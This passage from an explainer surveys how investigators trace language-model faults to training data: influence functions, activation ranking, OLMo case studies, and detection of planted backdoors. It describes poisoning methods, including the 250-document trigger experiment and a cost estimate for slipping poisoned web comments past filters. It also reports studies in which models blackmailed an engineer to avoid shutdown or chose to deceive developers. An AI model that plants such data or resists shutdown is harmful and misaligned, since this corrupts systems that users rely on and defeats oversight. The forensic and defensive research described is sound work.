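A very small model shows what the terms mean. Suppose it predicts how many minutes late a bus will be, always gives the same number, and has learned from four delays of 2, 4, 4 and 10 minutes. Its loss on each example is the squared difference between its prediction and the actual delay. The prediction with the lowest average loss is the mean, 5. To estimate how much the 10-minute delay contributed, an investigator needs three values:

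| Term | Meaning | Value for the 10-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| ∇φ | How fast the behaviour changes as the model's parameter changes | 1, because the behaviour is the parameter itself |
| ∇ℓ(z) | The slope of the loss on this example, which gives the strength and direction of its pull on the parameter | 2 × (5 − 10) = −10 |
| H | The curvature of the average loss, which measures how strongly the data as a whole resist a change | 2 |

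With a single parameter, H⁻¹ is 1 ÷ H, so the influence is −1 × ½ × −10, or 5. This is the rate at which the prediction rises as the example gains weight. Each example has a weight of ¼ in the average, so removing this one should lower the prediction by about 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, to 3.75. Retraining on 2, 4 and 4 gives 3.33. The estimate is off because the formula is accurate only for very small changes, and this one removes a quarter of the data. With 400 examples, the error would be negligible.

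In a large model, ∇φ and ∇ℓ(z) are gradients, which are lists with one slope for each parameter, and H is a table with a row and a column for each parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that table has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate H. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop before that.

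### Comparing gradients and activations

A method that needs less compute leaves out H and compares gradients directly. The gradient of a harmful answer shows how to change each parameter to make that answer more likely. If a training example pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction, the two gradients have a cosine similarity close to 1, and the example is treated as a possible cause.

This method works less well on long answers because most of the words in a harmful answer are ordinary, so its gradient mostly reflects ordinary writing. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, therefore compared the training data with confirmed harmful training examples. A classifier flagged fewer than 200 candidates, people checked them, and the researchers searched the remaining data for examples whose gradients were similar to those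 of the confirmed ones.

Xiao and Aranguri compared activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They started with 150 harmful requests that the earlier copy of OLMo 2 refused. The later copy complied with these requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction. For each request, Xiao and Aranguri fed both answers to the earlier copy and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. They averaged these differences over all 150 requests to get a behaviour vector, which represents the change from refusing to complying.

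They then made a vector for every preference pair by subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the behaviour vector. Suppose there were only two activations and the behaviour vector was (3, 4). A pair with the vector (6, 8) points the same way and scores 1. A pair with the vector (−3, −4) rewards the opposite behaviour and scores −1. A pair with the vector (4, −3), which might reward longer answers, scores 0.

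To check the behaviour vector, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the earlier copy's activations as it answered. The model began to obey harmful requests that had formatting instructions but still refused nearly all the others. So the vector had captured this particular fault, not just a general willingness to do harm.

One pair near the top of the ranking contained a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, with the poem as the accepted answer and a refusal as the rejected one. The pairs at the bottom rewarded refusals, even of a harmless request for a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. Training on the dataset therefore rewarded the model both for complying and for refusing.

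### Retraining on edited data

A high score shows only that a pair resembles the fault. To find out whether the pairs caused it, Xiao and Aranguri edited the data, repeated the preference training from the earlier copy and tested each new model on the 120 requests:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
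| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote answers | 84% |

The first row is a counterfactual test and provides good evidence that these pairs together caused much of the fault, though some of the 30,000 may have contributed nothing.

The 78% reduction doesn't mean that those pairs caused 78% of the harmful answers. Swapping the labels removes 30,000 examples of complying and adds 30,000 examples of refusing, which might have reduced harmful answers whatever their cause. Swapping also made the model slightly worse at maths.

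The 84% isn't directly comparable with the 63% either. Xiao and Aranguri dropped every pair in which any of the four models had written either answer. If all 20 models had written equal shares, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, whereas 30,000 pairs are only 8%. Some of the larger effect may come from training on fewer preference pairs. The choice of models was also uncertain, because each ranking method they tried gave a different four.

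Xiao and Aranguri compared their method with two others:

| Method | What it compares | Cost of ranking the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The pair's vector and the behaviour vector | About $30 |
| Gradients | The pair's gradient and the gradients of harmful answers | About $320 |
| AI judge | How toxic GPT-5-mini finds the accepted and rejected answers | $500 |

When Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs, the activation ranking worked best. The judge and the gradient method did better with the smallest set removed, which matters to an investigator who has time to read only a few thousand pairs. The $30 also excludes the cost of building the behaviour vector. To find their 150 requests, Xiao and Aranguri tried 8,000, running each one 100 times with and 100 times without a formatting instruction on both copies of the model, which gave GPT-5-mini 3.2 million answers to score.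 The gradient method used the same 150 requests, but the judge required none of this work.

OLMo 3, the next model in the series, had a related problem. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* examined the model's roughly 260,000 preference pairs and found some that rewarded obeying harmful requests presented as fiction. The researchers used the pairs to predict which behaviours training would strengthen, and their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned. To test the method on a known cause, they added mentions of goblins to some of the answers, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half its responses. They found the altered data and removed its effect. But they could only partly stop the model from inventing web links and from responding to nonsense about physics with flattery.

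### How reliable the rankings are

Influence functions have a mixed record on large models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones, then tried to identify which example had most influenced a harmful answer. The influence methods chose a harmful example at most 7.3% of the time, compared with 8% for picking at random. Comparing activations chose one 97.7% of the time. The harmful examples were clearly the cause, because a version trained only on the harmless ones gave harmful answers to about 0.5% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the one trained on both.

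Paulo and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested influence scores by removing examples and retraining. They trained OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a varied set of questions were harmful. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore helped identify which examples contributed most to the harmful answers, but removing the highest-scoring fifth still left most of those answers in place.

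The scores worked less well when they came from a different model, so an investigator who can't access the deployed model and uses a similar one will get a poorer ranking. Paulo and colleagues also could not explain why some examples were more influential than others. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but ranking the examples by those qualities worked less well than ranking them by influence score.

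Real training data come without a list of which examples caused a model's behavior, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out, so most tests use examples that the researchers added themselves. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attribution methods, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. It scored each method's ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranks above all the others. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method that compares activations scored 0.989. When the researchers added examples of a model safely refusing similar requests, its score fell to 0.585 because it misclassified many refusals as unsafe answers. The score for WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817.

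This problem should affect Xiao and Aranguri's method less, because subtracting the rejected answer cancels much of what the two answers have in common, including their topic. But most training data don't come in pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

No method in *DATE-LM* was best at every task. For finding the examples behind a factual claim, the best gradient method put 63% of the relevant examples in its top 50 on the same Llama model, compared with 31% for a keyword search. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of attribution scores also depends on how the developer trained the model. A method that works on one model may therefore need to be retested on another.

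*Under the Influence* (2026) explains that influence functions estimate the effect of removing one example and are prone to missing the effects of groups. This is a particular problem for investigating coordinated manipulation, because if 500 people plant the same false claim, each copy could get a low score, as with the two pages about the closed bridge. An investigator should therefore group similar examples first and test each group as a whole.

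### Behaviours without a short list of causes

Some behaviours don't come from a small set of examples. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained OLMo 3 on 25,000 example answers and looked for the causes of several habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. About 0.2% of the examples contained wording like this, so removing 10% should have been more than enough. They ranked the examples using activations, gradients and an AI judge, but removing the highest-ranked 10% reduced the habit no more than removing a random 10%.

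Even deleting every bold marker from the training examples did not make the model use bold text in fewer answers. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, every habit they were studying except refusal still appeared, though some were weaker. They suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned most of these habits earlier, and that any training as an assistant brought them out. Another possibility is that thousands of examples each contributed a little.

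Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. Removing the examples that the activation method or the judge ranked highest reduced refusals, and training on code alone did not produce refusals. The OLMo 2 fault was also a change in refusals, so Xiao and Aranguri may have studied a behaviour that is unusually easy to trace.

Rosser and Lee used a cut-down version of Ai2's training, and full training might give different results. The judge's ranking did work when they trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones. That model gave harmful answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge ranked highest reduced the rate to zero. Removing the top 6,000 by EK-FAC reduced it only to 12.2%, little better than the 13.9% from random removal.

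### Text that resembles an answer

Finding training text that matches an answer is much easier than finding the text that caused it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 3.2 billion documents in OLMo 2's training data for exact matches. It takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because Ai2 has sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase as if in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest matching passages, keeps those with the least probable wording and shows up to ten documents for each.

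In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found documents containing those words. But many other documents probably contain the same fact in different words, so OLMo would probably still state it if Ai2 removed all the matching ones. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes.

The real cause may also share no wording with the answer. The mocking poem has little in common with a false message about a competitor except that both reward the model for obeying a request it should refuse. Small edits can hide a copied source too. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when someone renames the variables in a piece of code, exact matching finds only short fragments that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranks first.

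Influence functions can find sources that share no wording with an answer, but incidental words sometimes skew their results too. According to *Concept Influence*, influence functions may pick out generic clusters of legal or tax text because the prompt contained legal or tax terms.

### Stories about AI

Causes are hardest to find in pretraining text, because there is so much of it and retraining is so expensive. The best-known suspected cause is writing about AI. In the simulations in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, AI models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, though Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. One explanation is that the models were trained on many stories in which an AI turns against people.

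Grosse and colleagues found some evidence for this idea in 2023. They took an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and searched for the pretraining passages that had most influenced it. For their largest model, the most influential passage was science fiction in which a ship's computer called Hal seems lonely and wants the crew to stay. The second was about a man close to death in a desert and had nothing to do with AI. They searched only part of the training text. Across the behaviours they studied, influence was spread over many passages, so removing the story about Hal would probably have changed little.

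Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the experiment that such a ranking can't replace. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each, changing only the material about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios came from articles and similar sources, and others from textbooks:

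| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The counterfactual test of ambient data in the second row shows that ordinary writing about AI made these models choose the misaligned action more often. It doesn't show that stories about evil AI were responsible, because the filter removed most discussion of AI, favourable or not. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks. The added documents described situations like those in the article scenarios, and they had no effect on the textbook ones. A model choosing at random would also pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% may reflect near-random choice more than a learned preference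 for misbehaviour.

After post-training, however, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The favourable documents still helped after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text.

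Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 chip. At the $2.50 an hour that Xiao and Aranguri assumed, each run would cost about $50,000, for a model far smaller than a commercial one.

Anthropic has since investigated why its Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might have had gaps that left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Most of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail tests the model acted on its own with tools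 such as email.

Several results support this. Further reinforcement learning made the experimental models behave better, which counts against the idea that rewards had caused the problem. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it were acting out a story about another AI. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

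Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude had "most likely" learned from science fiction what to expect of AIs. Their experiments don't establish this, because training on new stories can improve a model's behaviour whatever caused the problem, just as swapping labels can. To test the claim, Anthropic would have to remove the science fiction from the training data, pretrain the model again and repeat the blackmail test.

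If Kutasov and colleagues are right, stories in the training data and a gap in Anthropic's safety training together caused the misbehavior. The stories are ambient data, since novelists were not trying to change a language model. Anthropic could close the gap without knowing which stories mattered.

### From training examples to their suppliers

As with the comment praising Sol Azteca, an example's score doesn't depend on why somebody wrote it, so a ranked list gives very little information about intent.

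Even a very odd group of training examples can arise without coordinated manipulation. In the OLMo 3 data, Goodfire found a cluster of requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The data marked answers that told the story as accepted and refusals as rejected, and after training the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. One persistent user could have written all the requests, even though their number and narrow subject might suggest a campaign. A record of the account and date behind each request would show whether they came from one person or many.

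For OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri knew which model had written each answer, so they could trace individual pairs to the models that supplied them. This suggests an ordinary cause: some models in the pool obeyed requests that others refused, and GPT-4o preferred the answers that complied. Ai2 (2026) credits similar openness about individual answers, saved copies of the model and training recipes for the later work on OLMo 3.

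When people supply the examples, an investigator can compare each contributor's share of the suspect pairs with their share of the whole dataset. Suppose ten accounts supplied 1% of all pairs but 30% of the suspect pairs (900 of the 3,000 ranked highest). The people behind those accounts might be working together to corrupt the model, or the developer might have hired them to write difficult safety tests and given nobody else that job.

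The investigator should also retrain without the ten accounts' data, because adding up influence scores by supplier can mislead. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averaged the document scores for each source and found that, in several subject areas, the averages tended to run opposite to the effects measured by training. If the fault disappears after retraining, the accounts' data caused it. To learn whether the account holders intended to cause it, the investigator would need to see the instructions they received and any messages between them.

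## Poisoned models in the laboratory

Xiao and Aranguri couldn't check their results for OLMo 2 against a list of the examples that caused its fault, because nobody had one. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting bad data themselves and testing whether an investigator's methods find it. Most of these experiments use a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. For example, a model might read road signs correctly but mistake any stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. Several methods find the planted data well, at least in the conditions their inventors chose, but investigators can't always tell from the data alone that somebody planted it.

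### Clustering, unlearning and pruning

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) described what they believed was the first system for tracing a wrong answer back to planted training data. One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They added a yellow square to some pictures and gave them all the same wrong label. These pictures made up 10% of the training data. The trained model then gave that label to pictures with a yellow square. The investigator has the model, its training data and one misclassified picture, but doesn't know that the yellow square triggers the error.

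The program first estimates how forgetting each training picture would change the last layer of the model, and groups pictures with similar effects into two clusters. It then makes the model unlearn one cluster by training it a little further, until the model gives all ten classes equal probability for those pictures but still classifies the others correctly. This takes much less computation than training a new model.

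Next, the program runs the misclassified picture through the altered model. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the unlearned cluster was not needed to produce the error, and the program discards it as benign. It then splits the remaining pictures again and repeats the process until it can't discard any more.

Confidence is measured by the loss, which is −ln(probability of the wrong answer). In the yellow square test, the average losses were very different:

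| Model | Loss | Equivalent probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 91% |
| After unlearning an innocent cluster | 0.02 | 98% |
| After unlearning a planted cluster | 6.91 | 0.1% |

Shan and colleagues tested the program on nine combinations of attack and dataset, including one with malware. In each, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were planted (its precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the planted examples (its recall). Influence functions, which score examples one at a time, had precision and recall below 69% in the yellow square test.

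Some of the examples the program missed contributed little to the attack. In a face recognition test where the trigger was a pair of glasses, removing the missed photographs lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of planted photographs chosen at random. Evading the program was also difficult. When Shan and colleagues made the planted faces look more like ordinary ones, the trigger's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the program's precision fell only to 95.9%.

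They also used the program to check whether a mistake came from planted data at all. An ordinary mistake should depend on the training data as a whole, so unlearning either cluster should change it. If the program can't discard either cluster in the first round, it classifies the mistake as ordinary. It correctly classified all 500 ordinary mistakes they tried, 100 from each of five datasets.

That is a good result for scattered mistakes, but the program could still attribute an ordinary fault with a narrow cause to poisoning. Suppose 300 genuine holiday photographs show a bus beside a yellow square sign, and the model learns to label anything with a yellow square as a bus. Unlearning the other photographs would leave the mistake in place, so the program would probably classify the holiday photographs as planted.

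### Why influence scores miss planted examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found one reason why influence methods do badly at this task. They trained models to tell frogs from aeroplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled as aeroplanes. Models trained with the zeros always called a new zero an aeroplane, while models trained without them called it a frog about half the time. The added zeros clearly caused this difference, but none of the four standard influence methods consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples.

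The standard methods gave the zeros very low scores because the model learned them so easily. Once a model has learned an example well, the example's loss and gradient are both close to zero. The standard methods multiply by the size of this gradient, so they give these examples very low scores. Models often learn planted examples quickly because the examples all share the same simple pattern.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction, which they call renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length so that only its direction affects the score. Suppose the gradient of the wrong answer is (1, 0), a planted example has the gradient (0.01, 0), and an ordinary photograph has (3, 4). The usual score multiplies the matching entries and adds the products, which gives the planted example 0.01 and the photograph 3. After renormalisation, the planted example's gradient becomes (1, 0) and the photograph's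 becomes (0.6, 0.8), so the planted example ranks first, with a score of 1 against the photograph's 0.6.

The best version averages these scores over copies of the model saved during training, so a developer who hadn't saved copies could not use it. In a test on text, the researchers trained a language model called RoBERTa to judge whether a passage was positive or negative, using 50 planted examples and about 67,000 ordinary ones. The new scores identified the planted examples almost perfectly, but RoBERTa has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

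The correction also improved the ranking of ordinary photographs. When Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the photographs with the highest corrected scores from an unpoisoned training set, the model made more mistakes on the picture they were studying than when they removed those with the highest uncorrected scores.

### Twenty files among 80,000

Shan's method did much worse in a recent test on language models that write code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on 80,000 ordinary Python files and, for most attacks, 20 planted ones. The planted files taught it to respond to a trigger by suggesting unsafe code, such as code that connects to a website without checking the site's identity. Shan's method missed between 17% and 89% of the planted files, depending on the attack. Gao and colleagues explain that attackers design these files to look harmless,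 so the files don't form a separate cluster.

Their own program, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. It gives the bad suggestion to a language model, GPT-4.1, which describes what makes the code unsafe. CodeTracer then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code, and GPT-4.1 checks whether each one does the same unsafe thing. This takes about 47 seconds and costs 33 cents per suggestion. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, compared with 17% to 89% before.

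Gao and colleagues round the false positive rate for one attack to 0.00, but CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 ordinary files, or 0.05%. There were only 20 planted files to find, so about two thirds of the files it flagged were ordinary. For the other attacks with 20 planted files, the number of false alarms ranged from 25 to 72. These false alarms hardly matter to a developer cleaning up a dataset, but they would matter a great deal to the programmers who wrote the wrongly flagged files.

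Some of those programmers may have written the same unsafe code as a shortcut. CodeTracer searches for files that resemble the bad suggestion, and a careless programmer's file can resemble it as closely as an attacker's. Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer only on suggestions caused by a backdoor, so their results don't show whether it would identify a case in which nobody had planted anything.

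Searching for data that resemble the misbehaviour also fails if the planted data look nothing like the behaviour they cause. An attack called Phantom Transfer uses poisoned data that inspection misses. In such a case, CodeTracer would have no visibly unsafe file to find.

Tests on planted search documents had similar results. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents a program that detects planted documents and works out which answer the attacker wanted. It caught over 90% of attacks on nearly all the models tested, and with suitable settings it raised false alarms in fewer than 10% of clean cases. Even if one setting achieved both figures, a 10% false alarm rate would be too high for routine use where planted documents are rare.

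### Naming the contributor

All these methods produce a list of examples, but the investigator still has to find out who supplied them. This is easier in federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. The server's operator therefore knows which participant sent each change.

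*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLForensics as the first forensic method for such attacks. *UTrace* (2024) deals with a similar problem in private collaborative learning. According to Gao and colleagues, such methods work back from a misclassified input to find the participants responsible, typically using gradients that the server stored during training. A server that deletes each participant's changes after combining them would lose this evidence.

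Suppose the stored changes show that 3 of 100 hospitals repeatedly pushed the model towards missing a certain kind of tumour. The investigator then knows which hospitals to ask. They may have sabotaged the model together or bought the same faulty scanner. Jia and colleagues found that methods for blocking attacks during training often work poorly when participants' data differ widely. For the same reason, an honest hospital with unusual patients could be hard to tell from a dishonest one.

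### A hat on a cat

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method, however good, can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature of the data.

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs. Twenty of the cats wear party hats, and none of the dogs do. A model trained on these photographs may learn to associate hats with cats, and so classify a dog as a cat when a hat is added to its picture. Cat owners may have taken the 20 photographs at birthday parties, or an attacker may have pasted the hats onto ordinary cat photographs to create a backdoor.

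If the attacker pastes carefully enough, both stories can produce the same 1,000 files. A program given only the files must then return the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A better program or a faster computer would not help, because the files are equally likely under both stories (a likelihood ratio of 1).

Khaddaj and colleagues showed that such a backdoor works in practice. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. The trained model was more likely to classify pictures of other things as cats when they added a hat.

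An attacker may not need to plant a backdoor. In a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet photographs, adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make the model classify the picture as a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10, in which adding antlers to other pictures made models more likely to classify them as deer. Someone who discovered such a trigger in a deployed model could exploit it like a planted backdoor. An investigator who finds a trigger therefore can't conclude that somebody planted it.

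A method called EX-RAY tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones by comparing the trigger with the features that the model uses to distinguish the two classes. It classifies the trigger as natural if they match and as planted if they differ. This should work for the antlers, because antlers distinguish deer from horses. It would not work for the hats, because the birthday photographs and the pasted ones would produce the same model, so EX-RAY would give the same result for both.

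### Looking for the strongest feature

Every method of detecting backdoors therefore relies on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues list several that attackers have broken or could break. Some methods assume that planted examples look different from ordinary ones inside the model, and others that the trigger is small. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define strength as:

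strength of a feature at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average score for the given label on examples with the feature, after training on k other examples that have it. Suppose the average score for "cat" on new hat photographs is 40% after training on 10 hat photographs and 46% after training on 11. The strength of the hat at 10 is then 6 percentage points. If an eleventh photograph with grass adds only 0.2 points, grass is a much weaker feature. The assumption is that no other feature found in the same number of examples is as strong as the trigger.

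To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models for each of eight experiments, mostly on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used the results to estimate how much each training picture affected the model's answer on every other picture, then searched for groups whose members strongly supported one another. In the first experiment, 1.5% of the pictures were planted, and the model correctly classified only 20% of the pictures with the trigger. After the researchers removed the 10% of pictures with the highest scores and retrained the model, it correctly classified 85%.

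The removal worked as a defence, but the fact that a picture was removed is weak evidence that it was planted. The researchers removed about 5,000 pictures, and at most 750 of them were planted, so at least 85% were not.

The assumption failed at first in the second experiment, where 5% of the pictures were planted. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them, which was enough for the model to learn the trigger. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The AUC for separating planted pictures from ordinary ones was 0.61, compared with at least 0.97 in the other seven experiments. It rose to 0.99 when the researchers trained the models on 30% of the data instead of half.

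Khaddaj and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better backdoor, so a defence would have no reason to remove the trigger first. Removing the strongest feature first is sensible for a developer who wants a safe model. But strength measures a feature's effect on the model, so an investigator who finds the strongest feature still doesn't know where it came from.

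The argument about the hats applies only to an investigator who has just the training files. Other records can help show whether someone planted the photographs. If an older archive holds the same 20 photographs without hats, somebody edited them. If one account uploaded all 20 in an hour, planting is more likely, though a company that sells pet costumes might do the same. If 20 owners posted them on 20 different birthdays, years before anyone trained the model, planting is very unlikely. The pictures don't contain these facts, so the investigator can learn them only if somebody kept a record.

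### 250 documents

A very small amount of planted text can create a backdoor in a language model. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's pretraining text. Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in their input.

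The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. It didn't work reliably at any size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The number of documents may matter more than their share because the trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so adding ordinary text does little to change what the model learns about it.

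Finding 250 documents in a pretraining set is much harder than finding 20 files among 80,000. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, roughly a million for each planted one. A test that found all 250 but wrongly flagged one ordinary document in 10,000 would produce about 26,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of the flagged documents would be planted. An investigator who knew the trigger could search for it, but the model behaves normally without the trigger, so it can't be inferred from the model's everyday answers.

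Anthropic cautions that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and that earlier researchers found others, such as ignoring safety rules, harder to plant. The company also doesn't know whether the same number of documents would be enough for larger models. The experiment started with the documents already in the training set, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them there.

### From a comment to the training set

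In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often an attacker could do this by posting comments on other people's websites. They looked for comments on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, then simulated an attack by replacing real comments with planted ones in copies of the pages. The planted comments were questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average. The researchers then ran the pages through the programs that Ai2 uses to turn web pages into training text.

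They found comments on 3.4% of pages. The program that extracts the text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all the filters: 28.8% passed basic rules about length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the test for English, and 47.1% of those passed the test for quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.00134, or about 0.13%

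To get 250 pages into the training data, an attacker would have to try 250 ÷ 0.00134, or roughly 190,000 pages:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | – | 190,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The extracted text includes the planted comment | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| The page passes the filters | 5.5% | 255 |

Most of these attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which is easy for a program that fills in forms.

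The estimate of 190,000 pages may be too low, because a page with comments doesn't necessarily accept new ones from strangers. In a larger sample of pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% had forms that people could use without creating an account. An attacker who used only those forms would have to try about 820,000 pages to post the same number of comments. The researchers did not post anything on real websites, so they could not measure how many comments spam filters or moderators would remove.

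The figure of 250 is also uncertain here, because it comes from Anthropic's experiment, where documents averaged nearly 1,700 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50. Graf and colleagues also wanted to plant opinions, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus, and ordinary web pages contain plenty of evidence about both companies. In the smallest dose they tried, planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens. For their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, that is about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. An attacker would have to try about 7.7 million pages to get that many into the training data.

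That dose had a clear effect before post-training. The 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the attacker's company in 63.7% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without planted text. After post-training, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%. Even with 100 times as much planted text, the difference after post-training was only 2.6 percentage points. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones. Users of the finished chatbot might never notice such a small change, and an investigator would need many repeated questions to measure it.

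### What the filters leave behind

Such a campaign should be fairly visible on the web while it is under way, because thousands of comments praising the same company would appear on unrelated websites. Each website might hold the commenter's account name, the time of posting and an IP address, and researchers could link the accounts as they linked the fox8 accounts on Twitter.

Much of this evidence never reaches the training set. Suppose 250 accounts post the 6,300 comments, about 25 each. Only 4% of the comments remain after extraction and filtering, an average of about one per account. Methods that link accounts by what they repeatedly share would have almost nothing to compare. In a trial on a test website, the extracted text included the commenter's name, but a name that appears only once is little help in identifying who else was involved.

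Removing duplicate documents would not expose the campaign either. Each comment is a small part of a different page, so the pages are not duplicates, and in the simulation this step removed none of the planted comments. An attacker could also have a language model word every comment differently.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which can remove the original wording while keeping the message. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite planted pages, the claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of them. Random characters like those in Anthropic's experiment survived in only 1.2%. Rewriting would therefore block some crude backdoors but leave many planted opinions in place, worded differently from the original comments on the web.

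An investigator might still be able to recover the originals. Common Crawl keeps the pages as it collected them, and Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates to see when new comments appeared. This works only if the developer kept the web address of every training document. The website's own records may not last as long. Months can pass between the posting of a comment and the release of a model trained on it, and by then a moderator may have deleted the comment and the account that posted it.

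## The records that make attribution possible

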